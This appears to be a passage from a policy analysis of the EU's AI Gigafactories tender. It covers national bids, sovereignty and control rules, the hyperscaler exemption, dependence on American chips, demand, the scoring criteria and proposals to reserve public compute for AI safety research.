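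The deadline for large sites moved again in late November, from 3 to 30 December, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht* of 3 December. Both lots were therefore still open in early December 2026. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027. If it signs the first contracts in April 2027, those sites must start by October 2028 and the public payments will run until 2033.

At the July launch Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain were backing plans for the largest sites, as Haeck (2026), in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, reported. Two of these plans already had a location:

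- Portugal's is in Sines, on the Atlantic coast. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) put the national contribution at up to €200 million, which is the sum that a large site needs in Phase 1.
- Spain's is in Móra la Nova, in Catalonia, where the regional government has made more than 132,000 square metres of land available, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

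Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported in November that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The tender allows a multi-site bid if at least one site reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents. The EU's payment is then divided among the countries, generally in proportion to the number of chips at each site.

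Germany wants at least one gigafactory, but its potential bidders are hesitating. Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have left a consortium planned by the construction group Hochtief, Unternehmen-Heute reported, citing a Handelsblatt article based on three unnamed insiders. All three companies declined to comment. According to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*, Deutsche Telekom's chief executive has set conditions for taking part because he expects the tender to leave a site underused.

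### Who may control a site

The tender's sovereignty rules are meant to keep each site under European control. Every bid must name an organisation to coordinate the project, and EU entities or citizens must effectively control that organisation. EuroHPC looks beyond majority ownership when it checks this. Veto rights, board composition, and commercial or financial links can all count as foreign control.

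Other members of a consortium face looser rules. They can come from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies that includes the United States. An American cloud company could therefore join, as long as it did not control the coordinator.

The site and the legal entity that hosts it must each be in an EU member state. Staff of the host or the coordinator must carry out the critical technical work inside the EU. Data about the site's core operations must also stay in the EU and not be subject to foreign law. European officials worry, for example, about the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

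The consortium must also screen requests for access, and a public governance body must approve any agreement with a non-EU customer that might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. The same body must authorise substantial changes of ownership, so a consortium that wins the contract as a European company cannot then be sold abroad without permission.

EuroHPC excludes any bid that fails its eligibility conditions on where the site is and who controls the coordinator. It assesses data protection, technical operations and user screening when it scores the bids, so evaluators have more discretion over these criteria.

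### The exemption for hyperscalers

The tender exempts services run by anchor customers other than the public bodies from the site's general conditions on sovereignty and data location. It names hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A hyperscaler may rent part of a gigafactory, run its own services there and sell them to its own customers.

*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (September 2026), an opinion piece by the European digital policy think tank Open Future, argues that this exemption could defeat the programme's purpose. Bidders must show that they can find customers, but those customers need not be European. The companies with enough demand to fill such large sites are often the American ones the EU wants to depend on less. The article cites a Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for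 about 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. It adds that American investors already finance much of the sector, so both the customers and the capital could come from the United States.

The example above supports the concern about customers. If public bodies take 11% of a site's computing time, the consortium has to sell the other 89%, and a single contract with a hyperscaler would be the easiest way to satisfy its lenders. The concern about capital is harder to judge until EuroHPC has chosen consortia.

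The tender contains safeguards. A consortium that starts with a few large customers must present a plan, with dates, for attracting a wider range of European users. The screening of final users also covers capacity that a hyperscaler has rented, and the consortium must prevent data leaks from the underlying infrastructure. These rules protect the rest of the site from the hyperscaler and give public authorities some say over who uses the site, but they do not protect the hyperscaler's own European customers from American law. Those customers would get much the same service as in any other data centre that the company rents in Europe.

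### Dependence on American chips

European control of a site does not extend to the supply of its processors. Nvidia is American, and so are the main alternatives to its chips, AMD's GPUs and Google's AI chips. Since IT CAPEX includes the processors, a large part of the investment will probably go to American suppliers.

The tender is stricter about software than about chips. It expects each site to be running a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software within four years of opening, with as much open-source code as possible. It only encourages bidders to introduce European chips by Phase 2, and lets them decide whether those chips are mature enough. It also rewards bids that use the most advanced processors available, which gives consortia a reason to keep buying American ones.

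The United States has shown how it could use this dependence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export rules that would have let ten EU member states buy advanced AI chips almost without limits and capped sales to the other 17, including Greece and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May 2025, before the caps applied. A similar rule could prevent a gigafactory from expanding from 40,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it would not disable chips already installed.

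## Can publicly allocated compute make Europe competitive or favour trustworthy AI?

The Commission's case for gigafactories is that Europe trails the United States and China in AI mainly because it lacks compute, and that public commitments will get that compute built. Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose?*, argued that the case also depends on European customers wanting enough compute to fill the sites.

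### Whether compute is what Europe lacks

Compute matters for competitiveness in AI. Sieker reports that the compute needed to train a leading model has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and that American and Chinese companies operate 95% of the world's commercially available AI compute.

Model development is just as concentrated. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Sieker counted 36 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by October 2025. American developers had built 28 of them and Chinese developers six. The other two came from France's Mistral, the only European developer on the list. The EUROPA consortium's planned model may not add to the European total, since it would need only about 4 × 10^24 operations to train if a tenth of its parameters are active.

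Europe may have few frontier developers because it has little compute, or little compute because few of its companies have needed more, and these figures do not show which. The second explanation fits OpenAI, which greatly expanded its data centres after ChatGPT succeeded in 2022. Sieker also blames legal limits on training with web data and a shortage of talent. In 2022, 57% of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States, compared with 16% in the United Kingdom, France and Germany combined.

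American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips. Kyosovska and Renda point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless built R1, a model competitive with American ones, on about 2,000 Nvidia GPUs that were not the most advanced available. JUPITER has twelve times as many, and even Luxembourg's planned AI machine is to have at least 2,100. A shortage of chips therefore cannot fully explain why no European company did the same. However, a developer also needs compute for experiments and failed runs, and no company has JUPITER to itself.

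A gigafactory would substantially increase what a European developer could train. If each H100-equivalent performed 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, three times the speed assumed for the Grand Challenge prize, a large site with 100,000 of them would reach 10^25 operations in about four days.

But the largest training runs now use more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed that level in March 2023, and if training compute grew 4.4-fold a year from then, the largest runs would need about 250 times that level by the end of 2026. Using the entire site for three months would provide about 2.3 × 10^26 operations, less than a tenth of what such a run would need.

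The publicly allocated part is much smaller. At a large site, public bodies get time equivalent to 4,600 chips. If they use 60% of it for training and development, they get about 2.6 × 10^25 operations a year, enough for one or two models of a size first reached in 2023.

### One anchor customer or many smaller ones

Idle chips lose money quickly, so the owners of large AI sites need customers before they build. Sieker describes two ways to find them. In the anchor customer model, one developer commits to renting most or all of a site, as OpenAI has done with sites run by Microsoft and Oracle. In the multi-client model, the owner rents smaller amounts of computing power to many companies, universities and startups.

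The anchor model suits the Commission's original goal of training frontier models, but Sieker thinks it is unlikely to work in Europe because Mistral is the only local developer large enough. Mistral, the most obvious anchor customer, also has other options. It has agreed to be the anchor customer for a campus near Paris, planned by the cloud company Fluidstack, with 500,000 H100-equivalents. The seven gigafactories together must have 220,000 in Phase 1 and 600,000 at full size. The Paris campus was still a plan when Sieker wrote, and such projects often end up smaller or later than announced. *From Chips to Grids* (interface, 2026) reports that Mistral has also committed €1.2 billion to an AI site in Sweden, attracted by relatively cheap, low-carbon electricity.

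Sieker therefore recommends the multi-client model, although gigafactories would then have to compete with "neoclouds", companies such as Nebius and Nscale that specialise in renting out AI chips, often cheaply. Nebius and Nscale are both European, so a gigafactory could not win customers from them just by being European. Sieker suggests that gigafactories compete by offering help for new users, ready-made software and continuing support, and perhaps by specialising in an industry with steady demand, such as carmaking in Germany.

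EuroHPC has since adopted much of this advice. It buys services as well as GPU hours, and it gives bidders credit for letters of intent and advance contracts from customers. Nscale's part in the Nordic-Baltic bid shows that a neocloud can be a partner as well as a competitor.

### The evidence on demand

Nobody has measured how much compute Europe's smaller users would buy, and Sieker calls their demand difficult to assess. Kyosovska and Renda note that only 13.5% of European enterprises used AI in 2024, against an EU target of 75% by 2030. The share has almost certainly risen since, but it is a poor measure of demand for gigafactories because many of the firms using AI rely on finished products that run in someone else's data centre.

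In *The AI Gigafactory*, Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou (2026) describe a discussion they held with four other experts in Amsterdam in March 2026. All the experts agreed that the programme had no clear and attractive business case. One of them, Anushka Mittal, doubted that many startups want to develop foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt). Another, Leevi Saari, said that engineers at startups care more about efficiency and ease of use than about sovereignty. These are the views of a few critics rather than market data, but they match Martins's complaints that EuroHPC's machines are slow to access and awkward to use.

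In the tender, EuroHPC JU will have financial experts examine each bid's costs, customers and funding, and will reject any bid that scores below 15 out of 25 for its business model and market strategy. This should stop the weakest projects, but it cannot ensure that the others serve European customers, because a hyperscaler's contract also counts as demand. Global demand for AI chips is enormous, so a site that mostly serves American cloud companies, as Open Future fears, may be a more likely failure than an empty one.

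### How the sites compare with private ones

If the seven gigafactories only met their required minimums of 120 megawatts (MW) for each medium site and 150 MW for each large one, they would together support 930 MW of computing equipment. That is slightly less than the capacity of one American site, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated that Colossus 2 had 946 MW in September 2026.

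Phase 1 is smaller still. EuroHPC's indicative figures are 15–30 MW for a medium site and 20–50 MW for a large one, which adds up to 120–270 MW for all seven. The largest private sites will probably have grown by the time the first Phase 1 sites open in 2028.

Electricity also limits how fast Europe can catch up. According to interface, new sites often wait years for a grid connection. OpenAI paused a data-centre project in the United Kingdom in April 2026, citing high electricity costs and uncertain regulation. interface warns that badly planned sites could become "power-intensive prestige projects" that discourage other industries from switching to electricity.

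Under the tender's figures, a site could end up with more power than it uses. EuroHPC counts one of AMD's new MI455X chips, which draws 2.5 kilowatts, as 6.8 H100-equivalents. A large site could therefore reach 100,000 H100-equivalents with about 14,700 of these chips, drawing 37 MW. If GPUs account for about 40% of a site's total power, as interface estimates, the whole site would need about 92 MW, well below the required 150 MW. The consortium could use the spare power for more chips if it had customers for them. EuroHPC gives extra points for up to 200,000 H100-equivalents and accepts a lower power capacity if the bidder can justify it.

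### Whether sovereignty is a better goal

EuroHPC's tender describes the aim as "world-class sovereign AI computing infrastructure" for researchers, public authorities and companies, so EuroHPC can argue that it is not trying to build more computing capacity than xAI. A hospital or ministry may want to run AI on sensitive data without exposing the data to American law, and that takes far less compute than training a frontier model.

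This is a stronger case than the one about catching up, and the large share of time set aside for finished services fits it well. But it justifies a different programme. Several moderately sized sites with reliable public customers would meet the need, and there would be little reason to require 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place. The Commission still promises competitiveness as well, so it is fair to judge the programme on both goals. For competitiveness, public compute looks most useful to companies that already have the people and a product, such as Tilde and Unbabel, and is much less likely to create new frontier developers.

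### Conditions on users and preferences among them

The EU also says that its compute should support trustworthy AI. It could set conditions that every user must meet, such as obeying the AI Act or data protection law. It could also give preference to especially valuable work, such as AI safety research, through more computing time, lower prices or earlier access. The programmes set several conditions, but their preferences serve goals other than trustworthy AI.

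| Programme | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI Grand Challenge | Civil use only | None for safety or public benefit |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Comply with the AI Act | Efficient "mixture-of-experts" models |
| AI Factories | "Trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with Union values | Free time for SMEs and public research; priority for winners of certain EU awards |
| AI Gigafactories | Comply with the AI Act and data protection law | Focus on startups, scale-ups and SMEs; services for public administrations |

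The Grand Challenges also required winners to share some of their results, which benefits the public but does not make a model safer.

One defence of this approach is that the AI Act already binds any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever it trained the system. EuroHPC does not need to write a second rulebook, and as a small organisation that buys supercomputers, it would be a poor judge of AI ethics. But a requirement to obey the law adds little to existing obligations, and it weakens if the law does. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou noted in June 2026 that the Commission was seeking to limit and delay some obligations for AI systems through its Digital Omnibus package.

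On paper, the factories' broader condition goes beyond the law, but Kyosovska and Renda found that it had not led to any concrete research or evaluation programme.

Safety researchers can apply for ordinary access. The AI for Science route offers a university team enough computing time to study existing models, but the team would compete with teams from every other field and get no extra credit for working on safety. EuroHPC's total of supported projects does not show how many were about AI safety.

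### What earns points in the gigafactory tender

The gigafactory tender is the EU's best chance to build a preference for trustworthy AI into the sites, because bidders will design their services around the scoring. EuroHPC scores each bid in two parts. In the first part, technical quality counts for 40%, potential impact for 20% and financial feasibility for 40%, and the result makes up half of the final score. The second part adds the site's size, services and price.

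| Criterion | Share of final score |
|---|---|
| Technical quality | 20% |
| Potential impact | 10% |
| Financial feasibility | 20% |
| Number of chips, in H100-equivalents | 12.5% |
| Range and quality of services | 12.5% |
| Price, adjusted for chip performance | 25% |

No criterion rewards a consortium for reserving computing time for AI safety research. One technical criterion mentions "trustworthiness", but the word there mostly means protection from hackers and foreign governments. Evaluators look at encryption, the screening of users and whether staff in the EU run the critical systems. The criterion, which also covers user support, is worth 3% of the final score.

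Public benefit counts towards the score for potential impact. Sixty of that criterion's 100 points are for European added value, mainly technological sovereignty. The other 40 are for the effect on Europe's AI sector, which includes competitiveness, skills, science and "societal needs". Even if a bidder earned all 40 for benefits to society, they would make up only 4% of the final score. Energy efficiency and sustainability count for another 2% under technical quality.

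Safety earns some points through the finished AI services in Layer 3. Evaluators consider whether a site offers guardrails (software that blocks harmful or unwanted outputs), safety compliance tools and ways to audit a system against the AI Act. Together with other Layer 3 services, such as hosted models, these count for 6.25% of the final score.

If half of that goes to the safety tools, they are worth about three points out of 100. The bidder with the lowest price would lose the same number of points by raising its price by 14%. A consortium therefore has a reason to include good tools if they are reasonably cheap. The tools could help a small company that has no lawyers or safety engineers, and they are the tender's most practical support for trustworthy AI. But they mainly help users comply with existing rules and control existing models, and learning how to make future models safer requires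 research.

### Proposals to reserve compute

Kyosovska and Renda propose that each gigafactory have dedicated research tracks on AI safety, reliability and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and that this work shape the sites' technical design. Otherwise, they argue, the gigafactories could undermine the EU's claim to stand for trustworthy AI. They do not say how much compute the tracks would need or who would choose the projects.

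They also suggest reserving some compute for open models, which other developers can inspect and adapt. They cite BLOOM and Falcon as European precedents, although Falcon comes from a research institute in Abu Dhabi. Sieker mentions a similar option, dedicating compute to "Public AI" models from European labs. Open models would help outside safety researchers, who can do little with a model they can reach only through a company's website. But a developer cannot recall a released model if someone finds a dangerous use for it.

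Kyosovska and Renda's third proposal is to fund alternatives to today's generative AI, such as neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules so that their decisions are easier to trace. This is a riskier use of public money. The proposal rests partly on the view, in November 2025, that generative AI was falling short of what had been promised, and the progress of large models in 2026 has made that view hard to defend.

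Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou would go further and make access depend on goals that public institutions and civil society help set. They also want room for slower, peer-reviewed AI development with stronger guardrails. Their proposal conflicts with what companies ask for, because a public-interest test for every user would bring back some of the delay that Martins complained about.

### Whether contracts can steer access

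Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou doubt that the gigafactory model could carry out such proposals. They cite Charlotte Ducuing, one of the experts at their discussion, who argued that contracts and investment schemes are a poor way to "shape demand and access in a deliberate way". The EU will be what they call a "minority tenant", while private partners control most of the capacity.

They are right about the private share, which is 89% in the earlier example. The public governance body screens customers to protect security and strategic interests, but it has no mandate to favour socially useful work.

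The argument is weaker for the computing time that public bodies buy, because they decide who uses it and can change the mix of services in later contracts. They could reserve some of that time for safety research without asking the consortium to give up any commercial capacity.

Reserving 5% of the 200 million GPU hours that public bodies could buy each year across the seven sites would provide 10 million hours for safety research, about as much as four of the largest awards that companies can get from the AI Factories. At €2 an hour, the cost would be a modest €20 million a year. Deciding what counts as safety research would be harder, since any company that trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could claim to be doing it. EuroHPC could limit the reserve to teams that publish their methods and results, and have AI safety specialists review the applications.
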